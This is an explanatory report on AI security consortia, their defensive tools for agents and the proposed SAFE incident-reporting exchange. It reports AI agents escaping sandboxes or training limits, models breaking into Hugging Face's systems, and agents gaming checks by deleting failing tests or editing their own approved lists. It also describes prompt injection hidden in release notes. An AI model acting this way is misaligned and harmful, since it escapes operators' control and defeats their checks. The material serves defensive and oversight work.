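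Infosecurity Magazine could not establish at the time why the three had stayed away. The Stack later attributed Anthropic's decision to Amodei's concern that people would turn open-weight models into weapons. That fits the statement he published on launch day, though he was replying to the letter. That concern explains OpenAI's and Google's absence less well, since both signed the letter within days.

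The three companies are evidently willing to do security work with NVIDIA under the Linux Foundation. Techzine lists all three among the backers of Akrites, alongside NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June with a shared team for responding to security incidents and a single process for disclosing flaws. Under such a process, someone who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maintainers, who prepare a fix before the details become public.

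Unlike the other consortia, the Alliance also campaigns. In its launch post, NVIDIA calls on policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and argues against blanket restrictions on the most capable ones. A company that joins publicly supports that position. This is a good reason for Anthropic to stay out, but a poor one for Google or OpenAI, which have already publicly supported something similar. Commercial rivalry may matter more to those two. All three companies are reportedly planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

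Any rules the Alliance adopts will not bind the developers of the leading closed models unless they join. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that those developers "need to be at the table". This limit is especially awkward for SAFE because the summer's best-known incidents involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### CoSAI's board and committees

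All three companies joined the Coalition for Secure AI. It is an open project of OASIS Open, which already had procedures for writing technical standards when the coalition began in July 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* lists six premier sponsors at the launch: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. Another eight organisations joined as founding sponsors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

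A Project Governing Board manages CoSAI's overall agenda. In October 2024, CoSAI set up a Technical Steering Committee below the board (Coalition for Secure AI, 2024). The committee advises the board, oversees the project's releases and manages the workstreams, working groups that each take one subject. The first three dealt with the software supply chain, preparing defenders, and governing AI security risks.

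The project elected J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic to lead the committee. Companies that disagree strongly about open weights can evidently run a technical committee together, at least when its charter doesn't cover that issue.

CoSAI's sponsors change over time. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* lists eleven premier sponsors after a year, including the accounting firm EY and the security company Zscaler. Intel, one of the original six, is not on the list. Meta later joined as a premier sponsor, when CoSAI had more than 40 partners, according to SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*.

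The *Join Us* page of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) promises members recognition as leaders in secure AI, access to shared research and a part in shaping the field. Members help write guidance, but following it is voluntary, as with most of what standards bodies publish. A sponsor can pay and send an engineer to the meetings without changing its own systems. Customers or regulators may later give a CoSAI recommendation force by insisting on it.

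CoSAI's structure still has a practical advantage over a list of partners, because a reader who spots a mistake in a CoSAI paper can find out which workstream wrote the paper and which committee oversaw its release. Outsiders can't easily tell who in the Alliance has the authority to approve or reject a tool or remove a member.

### The AI Alliance as a legal organisation

*About AIA* puts the AI Alliance's membership at 200 organisations, up from just over 50 in December 2023. The Alliance also has a more formal structure than its launch suggested, with several legal entities, including a 501(c)(6) trade association. This is the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, which pay no income tax on their main activities and are free to lobby. The Alliance makes this association responsible for lobbying on policy and establishing commercial practices or standards.

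Each entity has a governing board that handles money, legal compliance, intellectual property and contracts, and can delegate these jobs to committees. The boards generally stay out of the daily decisions of projects and working groups. This suits software because engineers can change a design without waiting for a board meeting. It also means that a board, despite its legal authority over the organisation, doesn't judge whether a tool is safe to publish unless it chooses to step in.

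The AI Alliance's purpose has narrowed since its launch, when its plans ranged from chip software to training. It now describes itself as a community that speeds up businesses' use of specialised AI agents by building and testing reusable components and sample applications. Its leaders include Anthony Annunziata, who is responsible for open-source AI at IBM, and Rebecca Weiss, the executive director of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

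Safety work can fit within that purpose, since businesses need agents that behave reliably. But members of a project to get agents into use faster have little reason to require one another to slow down. If the trade association wrote standards, they would be closer to a shared rule than anything in the launch announcement, though members would have to follow them only if the terms they had accepted required it.

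### NVIDIA's role in the Nemotron Coalition

The Nemotron Coalition works more like a joint development project than a membership organisation. NVIDIA announces who has joined and when releases are due. Any firm terms between NVIDIA and the smaller companies, such as who may use their data, are presumably in private contracts.

The public promises are weaker because NVIDIA's launch release carries the usual disclaimer that its product plans are not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". The disclaimer is there so that customers and investors don't treat a planned feature or date as part of a contract. NVIDIA therefore broke no obligation to the public when Nemotron 4 slipped to early 2027.

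### Members that contribute nothing

A member that pays its fees and then does nothing risks little under these groups' published terms. Non-payment is the clearest breach. The Linux Foundation reserves the right to refuse a company entry to its financial services fund if the company owes money to the foundation or another of its funds. The Alliance's home page lists no penalty for inactivity and no procedure for removing members.

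Some members have said what they will do. Elastic, which makes search and security software, promised research, tools and architectural knowledge when it joined. NVIDIA's two main posts about the Alliance, from July and August, together describe contributions from 23 members, including NVIDIA, or about a fifth of the 122 on the October list. The share of members contributing is probably higher, because NVIDIA presents only a selection in the August post and says more tools are on the way.

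Those posts also use "contribution" loosely. Hugging Face's entry is Safetensors, a file format for storing model weights safely, which the company gave to the PyTorch Foundation, not the Alliance. Akamai's is mostly reports on internet attacks. Both may be useful to defenders, but neither shows that the company took on new work because it joined.

Consortia have reasonable grounds for asking so little of members. Open-source projects often depend on a few active contributors and a much larger number of users, and a company that only tries out the tools can still find faults in them. A high entry requirement would keep out small firms and universities. But with such low requirements, a customer can learn almost nothing from a company's membership about how carefully it builds or tests its own AI.

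Akrites asks more of its members. It invites organisations that contribute engineers or money to the security of critical open-source software, and its founding members committed staff, expertise and funding. Those commitments concern shared software, not anyone's AI models, but they show that competing companies will contribute staff and money to join a consortium when its task is specific enough.

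## The safety and security tools the consortia offer

Most of the tools that Alliance members have published protect companies that run AI agents. A hypothetical example shows how they fit together. A company's payment system uses an open-source package for reading dates, whose maintainers have released version 2.4 to fix a security flaw. An engineer asks a coding agent to install the new version, repair anything that breaks and submit the change for review. The agent uses an open-weight model running on the company's own machines.

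This routine job is risky because the agent has to download and run code that strangers wrote, and read the company's own source code. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, a set of conference slides on agent security at Uber, warn that attacks through packages and other outside components are "not rare" and quickly becoming more common. Their remedy includes an internal package store that delays new releases so that others can discover a malicious version first.

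### The model file

The company first has to load its model. Developers used to share many models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and these can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Someone who uploads a doctored file can therefore take over the computer of anyone who loads it, even if they never run the model.

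Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores a model's weights without any instructions for the loading program to execute. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains only numbers. The loading program checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory.

This protection covers only the weights file. Some models come with separate Python files that the user must run, and those can still contain malicious code. Someone may also have trained the model to misbehave, which the loading program can't detect because harmful weights are numbers like any others.

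### Testing before release

The company then tests how the model behaves under attack. NVIDIA's Garak scanner runs probes, which are families of attack prompts, on the model. A prompt in one probe might be a request to translate a document that contains a hidden instruction to print a certain word. Garak sends each prompt several times because the model's answers can vary. A detector then checks the answers for signs that the attack worked, such as the attacker's word, and Garak reports a failure rate for each probe.

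Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is better suited to longer attacks. A tester sets a goal, and a second model writes messages to the target, reads its replies and tries again. PyRIT can disguise the messages by translating or encoding them, and it scores the replies and stores the exchanges. NVIDIA notes that it works with custom endpoints as well as common ones, so a tester can test a whole agent and not only its model.

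Both tools can find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. Suppose 300 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent (three divided by 300), at 95 percent confidence. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts at that rate would expect about 100 successes. The result also holds only for the version the company tested. Microsoft's RAMPART helps by turning earlier findings into tests that run again whenever the software changes.

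The AI Alliance has worked on a different kind of test, the benchmark, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and receives a score, such as the share of its answers that contain abuse. The Alliance's trust and safety evaluation project sorts risks into categories, matches benchmarks to them and recommends existing software to run the benchmarks, such as EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and IBM's Unitxt. The company could use these programs to compare two candidate models on the same questions. A good score on fixed questions is weak evidence of how a model will respond to someone who keeps changing the question, so the company would still need tools like Garak.

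### Identity

When the agent starts work, the company's other systems need to be able to identify it. Many agents run under an employee's login. Hu and colleagues found that agents at Uber ran privileged commands under the user's identity, which makes it hard for other systems to tell the agent from the employee or give it fewer rights.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs their own identities, and SPIRE is software that issues certificates under it. The technology company HPE contributes to both. A small SPIRE program on each machine gets details from the operating system about the process requesting a certificate, such as which account runs it or which container it belongs to. It compares these details with entries an administrator has registered. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed certificate with a name such as "package-updater", usually valid for about an hour. A company's code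 server can then check the signature and identify the program without a password.

A thief who copies the certificate and its secret key can use them only until the certificate expires. But the certificate identifies only the program making the request, so an agent that has just obeyed a hidden instruction still has a valid one. An administrator can also weaken the scheme with a careless entry, such as one that gives the agent's name to every program in the same user account.

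### Permission

The code server now knows who is asking and has to decide what to allow. Amazon's contribution, Cedar, is a language for writing such rules. The company could write two for this job:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"package-updater",
    action in [Action::"readCode", Action::"proposeChange"],
    resource == Repository::"payments"
);

forbid (
    principal is Agent,
    action == Action::"mergeChange",
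    resource
)
unless { context.humanApproved };
```

The first rule lets the package updater read the payment system's code and propose changes to it. The second stops any agent from merging a change into the official version unless a person has approved it. For each request, the code server sends Cedar the agent's name, the action, the target and any relevant context, and Cedar returns Allow or Deny.

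If the agent tries to delete the repository, Cedar returns Deny because no rule permits it, which Cedar's documentation calls an implicit deny. No rule permits merging either, but the explicit ban would still block it if a colleague later wrote a rule that lets every agent do anything in the repository, because one matching "forbid" overrides any number of matching "permit" rules.

Rules can also depend on the parameters an agent passes to a tool, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. For example, the company could let the agent call its installer only for packages on an approved list.

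*Cedar* (2024) describes how the language's designers modelled it in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and proved important properties of the design. The proofs are good evidence that Cedar applies rules as intended, but a company using Cedar can still write the wrong rules.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), so an error can disable a ban. If the code server fails to send the "humanApproved" value, for example, Cedar can't evaluate the ban on merging and drops it. With only the two rules above, the agent still can't merge anything, but with the colleague's broad rule in place, it can merge without approval. Cedar includes the error in its response, but somebody has to notice it. Cedar's validator can catch many such mistakes beforehand if the company describes the data it expects.

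Reusing names is also a risk. If the company retires the package updater and later gives its name to another agent, the new agent inherits the old one's permissions. Cedar's documentation therefore recommends long unique identifiers that nobody will use again.

### The restricted runtime

Cedar can only allow or deny requests from systems that use it for authorization, so it can't stop the agent from opening files on the agent's own machine or contacting an unknown server. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts those actions by running the agent in a sandbox that limits its access to files, network connections, system privileges and credentials.

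The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine, enforces the file limits. The agent can write to its working folder and read ordinary system files, but it can't open paths that the policy leaves out. Outgoing connections go through a proxy, which checks the destination and the program making the connection against an approved list. If nothing matches, the proxy blocks the connection and asks a human operator whether to allow it.

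OpenShell also hides passwords and access keys from the agent. The agent holds a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key only when a request goes to an approved address. If someone tricks the agent into printing its key, it prints the placeholder.

These limits provide most of the protection if version 2.4 turns out to be poisoned. Many packages run a script during installation, and a malicious one might search for the engineer's SSH keys (files that give access to other machines) and send them to the attacker. In a well-configured sandbox, the script can't read the keys or reach the attacker's server, even if the model doesn't detect anything wrong.

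But the agent needs some connections to do its job. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that every approved address is a possible route for leaking data. For instance, the agent has to send its finished work to the code server, so it could send confidential data there too.

An administrator can write narrower rules, such as letting the agent download from a package store but not upload to it. By default, though, OpenShell only logs violations of these rules and lets the traffic through. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to check that the rules are right, then switching to a mode that blocks violations.

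The sandbox software can also have flaws. On 25 August 2026, four weeks after the Alliance's launch, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker escape OpenShell's sandbox on Linux. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) rates its severity 9.9 out of 10, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. NVIDIA has since moved to a 0.1 series.

Security software often has serious flaws, and disclosing them is good practice. But NVIDIA overstated OpenShell's security when it introduced the software, saying that an agent could not override policies or leak private data "even if compromised". A flaw in supporting software also let OpenAI's models out of their test environment in July. A company that relies on a sandbox has to keep it up to date and assume that it may sometimes fail.

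### The harness

Inside the sandbox, the harness runs the agent. NVIDIA's version is NOOA, short for NVIDIA Object-Oriented Agents, which lets a developer write an agent as an ordinary Python class. A simplified package updater might look like this:

```
class PackageUpdater(Agent):
    """You update software packages."""
    approved: list[str]

    def may_install(self, version: str) -> bool:
        return version in self.approved

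    async def repair(self, test_report: str) -> Patch:
        """Change the code so that the failing tests pass."""
        ...
```

The first function, "may_install", is normal code that checks whether a version is on the approved list. An engineer can test it like any other function. The second, "repair", has three dots in place of code, so NOOA calls a model to do the work when the program runs. The function's name, description and inputs serve as the prompt.

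Suppose version 2.4 breaks two tests. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026), NOOA shows the model the task and a short preview of the test report. The model writes Python, perhaps to search the full report for error messages, and NOOA runs it in a restricted session and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits a result. NOOA then checks that the result has the right type, here a "Patch". If it doesn't, NOOA returns an error message so that the model can try again.

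This design keeps exact rules in code, where persuasive text in the release notes can't change them. It also makes the agent easier to review, because an engineer can see which decisions the model makes. The type check protects much less, because a patch that deletes the two failing tests is still a patch and would pass.

The model's code also runs with access to the agent's own data, so it could add a version to the approved list. "may_install" would then correctly report that the version is on the list. A careful developer would keep the list where the agent can't change it.

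NOOA blocks some dangerous Python functions and modules, but NVIDIA warns on the download page that these checks are "defense-in-depth guardrails, not a containment boundary". They catch common mistakes but can't reliably stop code written to evade them, because Python offers too many workarounds. For example, Python's ordinary function for opening files can reach any file the operating system allows. NVIDIA tells users to run the agents inside a container, a virtual machine or OpenShell.

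The same page says that NOOA records every model call and code execution by default. But if the program for viewing these records isn't running, NOOA turns recording off without a warning. A company that chose NOOA for its audit trail would need to check that recording was on.

A harness can affect an agent's accuracy as well as its safety. CrowdStrike (2026) used the same class of frontier models to look for software flaws with two harnesses. Nearly 80 percent of the flaws reported with a generic approach were false alarms, compared with about 20 percent with CrowdStrike's own security harness. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of reports it checked. Its harness also isn't NOOA, so the result supports the use of good harnesses in general more than it supports any tool in this example.

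### Filters

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a filter that checks the text entering and leaving a model. Developers can write rules for the user's request, documents the model will read, tool calls and the final answer. A rule can be simple code, such as a search for credit card numbers, or a call to another model that evaluates the text. NeMo Guardrails then passes the text on, changes it or blocks it.

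Mistral's Shieldstral can make such judgements. According to Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, users write their policy in plain language and the model returns a single safety score. Older filters usually have a fixed list of harmful categories and must be retrained if the list changes. Shieldstral has three billion parameters, small enough to run beside a larger model with little extra compute, and it can also check images.

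Suppose the release notes for version 2.4 contain a hidden instruction for AI agents to upload the company's configuration files. The company could have Shieldstral check the notes against a policy that forbids instructions aimed at an agent. If the score passes the company's threshold, the harness withholds the notes from the main model. A stricter threshold lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless notes.

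Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* reports that Mistral's own tests gave average F1 scores of 84.9 percent on text and 83.8 percent on tests that include images. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A filter with 85 percent on both would miss 15 of every 100 harmful items, and 15 of every 100 alarms would be false. Those tests measured content safety in general, so the company would need its own test to learn how well Shieldstral detects instructions hidden in release notes.

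It may not face many such attacks. Hu and colleagues found them "surprisingly rare" in production at Uber, and credit model developers' large investments in resisting them. But Uber's employees mostly used commercial coding agents, and a company that runs an open-weight model can't assume its model has had the same training.

### Logs

If the other layers fail, logs may still show what happened. Uber's ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) starts with a program on employees' computers that once an hour collects the records of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. ADR then reconstructs each session from the employee's request, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *ADR*).

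Ordinary security software might record that a process opened an SSH key. ADR's record would also show that the engineer had asked only for a package update, which makes opening the key look much more suspicious. Such records could also supply the details for reports under SAFE, the Alliance's draft incident-reporting scheme.

Reading every session closely would cost too much, so ADR screens sessions in two stages. First, a language model quickly checks them and clears the plainly harmless ones. A second model investigates the rest and can look up the source code of the agent's tools, descriptions of known attacks, and company rules. Suspicious sessions then go to human analysts.

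Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks based on Uber's experience, 42 of which contained attacks. It caught 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The best of three rival systems caught 17 and raised 34 false alarms. ADR was weakest on attacks that misuse an agent's permissions, catching one of five, though five cases are too few to tell how weak it is against them. On AgentDojo, a public test of attacks through planted instructions, it caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks.

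Sending every session to the second stage raised the share of attacks caught on Uber's benchmark from 67 to about 80 percent. It also produced two false alarms and cost 29 percent more per task. Uber accepted the lower detection rate because false alarms take up analysts' time.

ADR raised far more false alarms in real use than on the benchmark. Analysts judged 49 percent of the sessions they reviewed at Uber to be false alarms and 34 percent to be real problems. The remaining 17 percent came mostly from Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms were harmless but complicated sessions that ADR flagged as a precaution. That is reasonable, but a buyer who relied on the perfect benchmark score would underestimate the workload.

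The best-known figure for ADR comes from Hu and colleagues, who put its scale at more than 200,000 sessions a day on 30,000 machines in 2026. NVIDIA gives the same numbers in its list of Alliance tools. They are strong evidence that ADR can run across a large company, but they measure how much activity it processes, not how well it detects problems. The detection results come from a paper that describes a much smaller deployment, with just over 10,000 sessions a day.

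Because ADR collects records hourly, it can raise an alarm only after the agent has acted. At Uber, passwords and keys had often already left the company by the time analysts learned of the leak. Uber therefore added a simpler check that scans prompts for credentials before they reach the agent. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. According to Uber's *ADR*, the page for the public code, the open-source release does not yet include the prevention component, so the imaginary company would have to build its own.

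Analysts investigating an alarm have to search large logs, usually in a special query language. CrowdStrike trained a Nemotron model to translate plain questions into its query language and measured 96 percent "valid query accuracy", better than the closed models it tested. The term suggests that the queries were usable, but they may not have found the right events. CrowdStrike identifies the model as Llama Nemotron Super 49B, while NVIDIA attributes a 96 percent result to the smaller Nemotron Nano. The figure comes from one company's internal test of a search aid and doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped.

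### CoSAI's guidance

CoSAI's main advice on agents is a set of principles from 2025, which a company could satisfy with these tools or others. Under the principles, agents should be "human-governed and accountable", "bounded and resilient", and "transparent and verifiable", according to Journal of Cyber Policy. In the example, requiring a person to approve each merge puts an agent under human control, the sandbox limits what it can do, and the logs make its actions visible.

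The principles are useful as a checklist because a company can easily install one impressive tool and forget another layer. They are much less specific than a Cedar rule, and companies can follow them in form without achieving their purpose. Hu and colleagues found that some Uber employees approved more than 50 agent actions in a single session, and concluded that such approval was not real oversight. The imaginary company would do better to have its engineer carefully review the finished change once.

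### Which tools are new

Members had published most of these tools before the Alliance's launch.

| Tool | Contributor | First public | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE and others | 2017 | Gives programs an identity |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | 2022 | Stores weights without executable code |
| Garak | NVIDIA | 2023 | Tests models with known attacks |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | 2023 | Filters text |
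| Cedar | Amazon | 2023 | Sets permissions |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 2024 | Automates longer attacks for testing |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | March 2026 | Isolates agents |
| ADR | Uber | By May 2026 | Detects suspicious agent activity |
| NOOA | NVIDIA | July 2026 | Runs the agent |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | August 2026 | Scores text and images against a policy |

NOOA and Shieldstral are the tools with the clearest ties to the Alliance. NVIDIA calls NOOA one of its first contributions, and Mistral linked Shieldstral's release to its membership. The Alliance may have encouraged both companies to publish the tools, but it was probably not why they built them. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own training data and moderate its own products. NOOA came with a long research paper and results on several benchmarks,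 so NVIDIA probably started work on it well before the Alliance launched.

Old tools can be better than new ones. Companies have had years to find faults in SPIRE and Cedar, whereas NVIDIA still describes NOOA as research software. The tools' age matters mainly for judging what the Alliance has added. So far, the Alliance has mostly brought existing work together under one name.

Its members have also started to connect their tools, which may prove more valuable. The identity company Okta is developing examples that let agents in OpenShell sandboxes connect securely to business applications. Cisco's DefenseClaw adds automated security on top of OpenShell. A company combining ten separate tools by itself would have to do much of this work, and mistakes in connecting them, like the missing "humanApproved" value, can undo the protection.

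### The limit of optional tools

All of these tools are optional, even inside a company that provides them. Hu and colleagues report that many people at Uber consistently ran agents without a sandbox and in "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking for approval. An employer can at least block unapproved agents, as Uber did with OpenClaw.

Nobody has that power over a stranger who downloads the same open-weight model to attack the payment company. The attacker can leave out Cedar, OpenShell and the filters, and any logs stay on the attacker's machine. Some of the published tools may also help the attacker. Capital One's VulnHunter, for example, looks for security flaws in code, and an attacker can run it on someone else's open-source package.

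The company's own defences still work against this attacker. If the poisoned package can't read any keys or reach an outside server, it matters little which model helped to write it. But these defences protect only companies that have installed the tools properly. The model's developer would have to build protection into the weights to restrict how the attacker uses the model.

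## The proposed exchange for reporting AI incidents

When one of these defences fails, the company running the agent usually investigates in private, so other companies can make the same mistake. The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to pool the findings of these investigations. Members would have to report certain events by fixed deadlines, even when a report embarrassed them, which is more than the Alliance asks of them now.

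Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal. The Alliance published the text on GitHub as a request for comments, so anyone can suggest changes before the rules are final. According to Axios, the draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. The same rules would apply to open and closed models.

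### What members would report

Axios lists three kinds of incident that members would agree to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent might find an old password in a file and try it on another company's server, which rejects it.

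Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because companies almost never publish them. He also thinks the usual way of reporting software flaws is poorly suited to agents. Normally the software's maker issues a patch, and a public identifier lets users check whether they have installed it. But when a model uses access it should not have had, Krell says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". The same agent may behave well the next time it gets the same task. Krell's argument applies only partly to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models also used an ordinary software flaw that a patch could fix.

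Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would have to report a break-in even if its agent had mistaken the target for a simulation. The rule would cover the attacks Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, which happened while a configuration error left its test environment connected to the internet. The rule is sensible because a company could otherwise spend weeks debating what its model believed before deciding whether to report.

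Continued probing is harder to define, since the duty depends on what the operator suspects. A company that rarely checks its agents will suspect little and have little to report. In a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores gives the example of ROME, an agent that escaped its limits during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, but the team at first assumed it was a conventional security incident and identified its own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Such cases are a good reason to include cloud providers, which may notice an agent's behaviour before its operator does.

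### What evidence they would keep

After an incident, members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, traces (step-by-step records of what it did), tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories of evidence in the draft, including records of human approval.

These records help investigators distinguish causes that look alike from outside. If the package updater from the earlier example deleted a customer database, the prompt would show what the engineer asked for, the permissions would show whether an administrator had given the agent more access than it needed, and the approval record would show whether a person had agreed to the deletion. Without these records, the company might retrain or replace a model when the fault was a carelessly granted permission.

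NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder when he explained the proposal to Axios. The harness has access to most of what an agent does, but its log is much easier to lose than the data in a flight recorder, a protected device that aviation rules require on many aircraft. A harness log is an ordinary computer record that a company can switch off or delete, and NVIDIA's own NOOA can stop recording without warning.

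TinyFish argues that the evidence list also affects which incidents reach the exchange, because an event that leaves no records may never be reported. Companies with poor logging could appear safer than companies that record everything. To avoid this, SAFE would need to require members to keep adequate logs before an incident occurs.

### What the exchange would do with reports

SAFE would analyse the confidential reports for failures that recur across companies. Its reviews would cover the models, their safeguards and tools, the systems they run on, monitoring, human operations and outside suppliers. The Linux Foundation expects that SAFE could then publish reusable tests, detection rules, example configurations and guidance on responding to incidents.

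For instance, five members might each report that an agent found a password in an old log file and used it. On its own, each company might treat this as a housekeeping error. With all five reports, SAFE could identify a pattern and publish a test that plants a fake password and checks whether an agent tries it. It could also publish a rule that raises an alarm when an agent opens such a file. This is the most promising part of the proposal, because Alliance members already make tools that could run the test and apply the rule.

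### The deadlines

The draft sets five deadlines:

- **As soon as possible:** the member tells the affected organisations.
- **Within 72 hours:** it tells customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- **Within four business days:** it sends SAFE an initial confidential report.
- **Within 30 days:** it publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** it provides an update on its repairs.

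The draft contains two separate duties to notify different people. A company whose agent broke into a supplier's server would have to tell the supplier as soon as possible, and would have 72 hours to tell any customers whose data the incident had exposed. TinyFish lists both duties, while Axios mentions only notice "as soon as possible" and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the 72-hour rule.

The public report is the easiest to postpone because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to wording quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some details, since a report could reveal an unfixed flaw. But a company facing a possible lawsuit can nearly always find a legal reason to wait, so the 30-day deadline will be weak unless someone outside the company can review the decision to delay.

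### Applying the deadlines to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on Tuesday 21 July. SAFE did not exist at the time, but these published dates show what it would have required if both companies had been members.

OpenAI would have had the main duty to report, because its models had entered another company's system. Its deadlines depend on when it learned of this. The table assumes that the deadlines are counted from that day and gives the earliest and latest possible dates.

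| OpenAI's duty | If it knew on 11 July | If it learned on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Hugging Face | As soon as possible | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 16 July | 27 July |
| Publish a preliminary report | 10 August | 20 August |
| Give an update on repairs | 9 October | 19 October |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came well before either deadline for a preliminary report, so the exchange would have done little to speed up the public account. It could have made more difference in the days before, while Hugging Face was investigating an attacker it could not identify. If OpenAI already knew then, the exchange would have required it to tell Hugging Face without waiting for a public statement.

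Hugging Face would also have had to tell its customers if the intrusion had exposed their data. Counting from its announcement on 16 July, the deadline would have been Sunday 19 July. If it had recognised a credible exposure on the weekend of the break-in, the deadline would have been 14 or 15 July, before the announcement. Hugging Face might also have had to file its own confidential report, because an AI system had breached its information. That report would have been due within four business days, or by 22 July if counted from the announcement.

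Hugging Face had a log of the attacker's actions, and OpenAI had the instructions and test settings behind them. An exchange that received reports from both companies could have matched them, perhaps before either company worked out the connection on its own.

SAFE could not have required OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, to do any of this, because OpenAI was still outside the Alliance in August, according to SiliconANGLE. SAFE would have bound the victim, which was a member that month.

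### The aviation system that SAFE cites

The Linux Foundation gives the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how an industry can learn from its mistakes. Pilots and others in aviation use it to report safety problems voluntarily. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID article, once filed a report after flying his plane into the corner of a restricted area near a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out, so he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could have caused a collision in other circumstances.

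Accascina's report went to NASA, which runs the system but cannot punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not receive the original reports. This matters because a pilot who reported directly to the FAA would be giving evidence to the body that decides on penalties.

SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings, but TinyFish points out that reports would go to the Alliance itself. Many of the Alliance's members sell competing security products, so a company may hesitate to send them a detailed account of its weaknesses. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, and suggests the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that already monitors AI incidents.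 His proposal would bring in outside views without turning SAFE into a government agency, because he does not ask for these institutions to have a veto or see confidential reports.

According to TinyFish, the FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations that a pilot reports to the system within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report honest mistakes quickly, as well as a public-spirited one, whereas SAFE offers no such benefit for reporting.

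NASA protects the identity of pilots who report incidents by removing the part of the form that identifies them and returning it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. According to TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports without a breach of any reporter's identity. The SAFE draft includes removing identities as a principle, but anonymity would be harder to protect for AI companies than for pilots, because only a few companies train frontier models, while thousands of pilots might have misheard the same instruction. For example, a report about an unreleased model that broke into a model-sharing site would identify OpenAI even with every name removed.

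Anonymity matters less once a company has published its own account of an incident, which SAFE would often require within 30 days. But companies would want anonymity most for near misses, which may never become public.

The aviation system also makes its lessons public, through a searchable database and safety bulletins, while keeping reporters anonymous. Accascina wants SAFE to make its lessons public by default too, with any exceptions narrow, documented and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and warn of specific dangers but would not have the final say on publication. This matters especially for open-weight models, because many of the people who download and run them will never join the Alliance.

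The Linux Foundation and Boitano stretch the comparison by including accidents and flight recorders. ASRS mainly collects people's reports of problems that did not end in an accident. A separate body, the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and examines the recorders. SAFE would combine the two jobs. It would collect candid reports of near misses, which requires confidentiality, and also handle serious break-ins, where victims and the public have a stronger claim to know who was responsible. Separate procedures would probably work better than a single set of rules.

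### The lack of legal protection

Reporting an incident to SAFE would give a company no legal protection, or "safe harbour". Under the draft, as quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so a company's report to SAFE could become evidence against it, along with the prompts and logs it had preserved.

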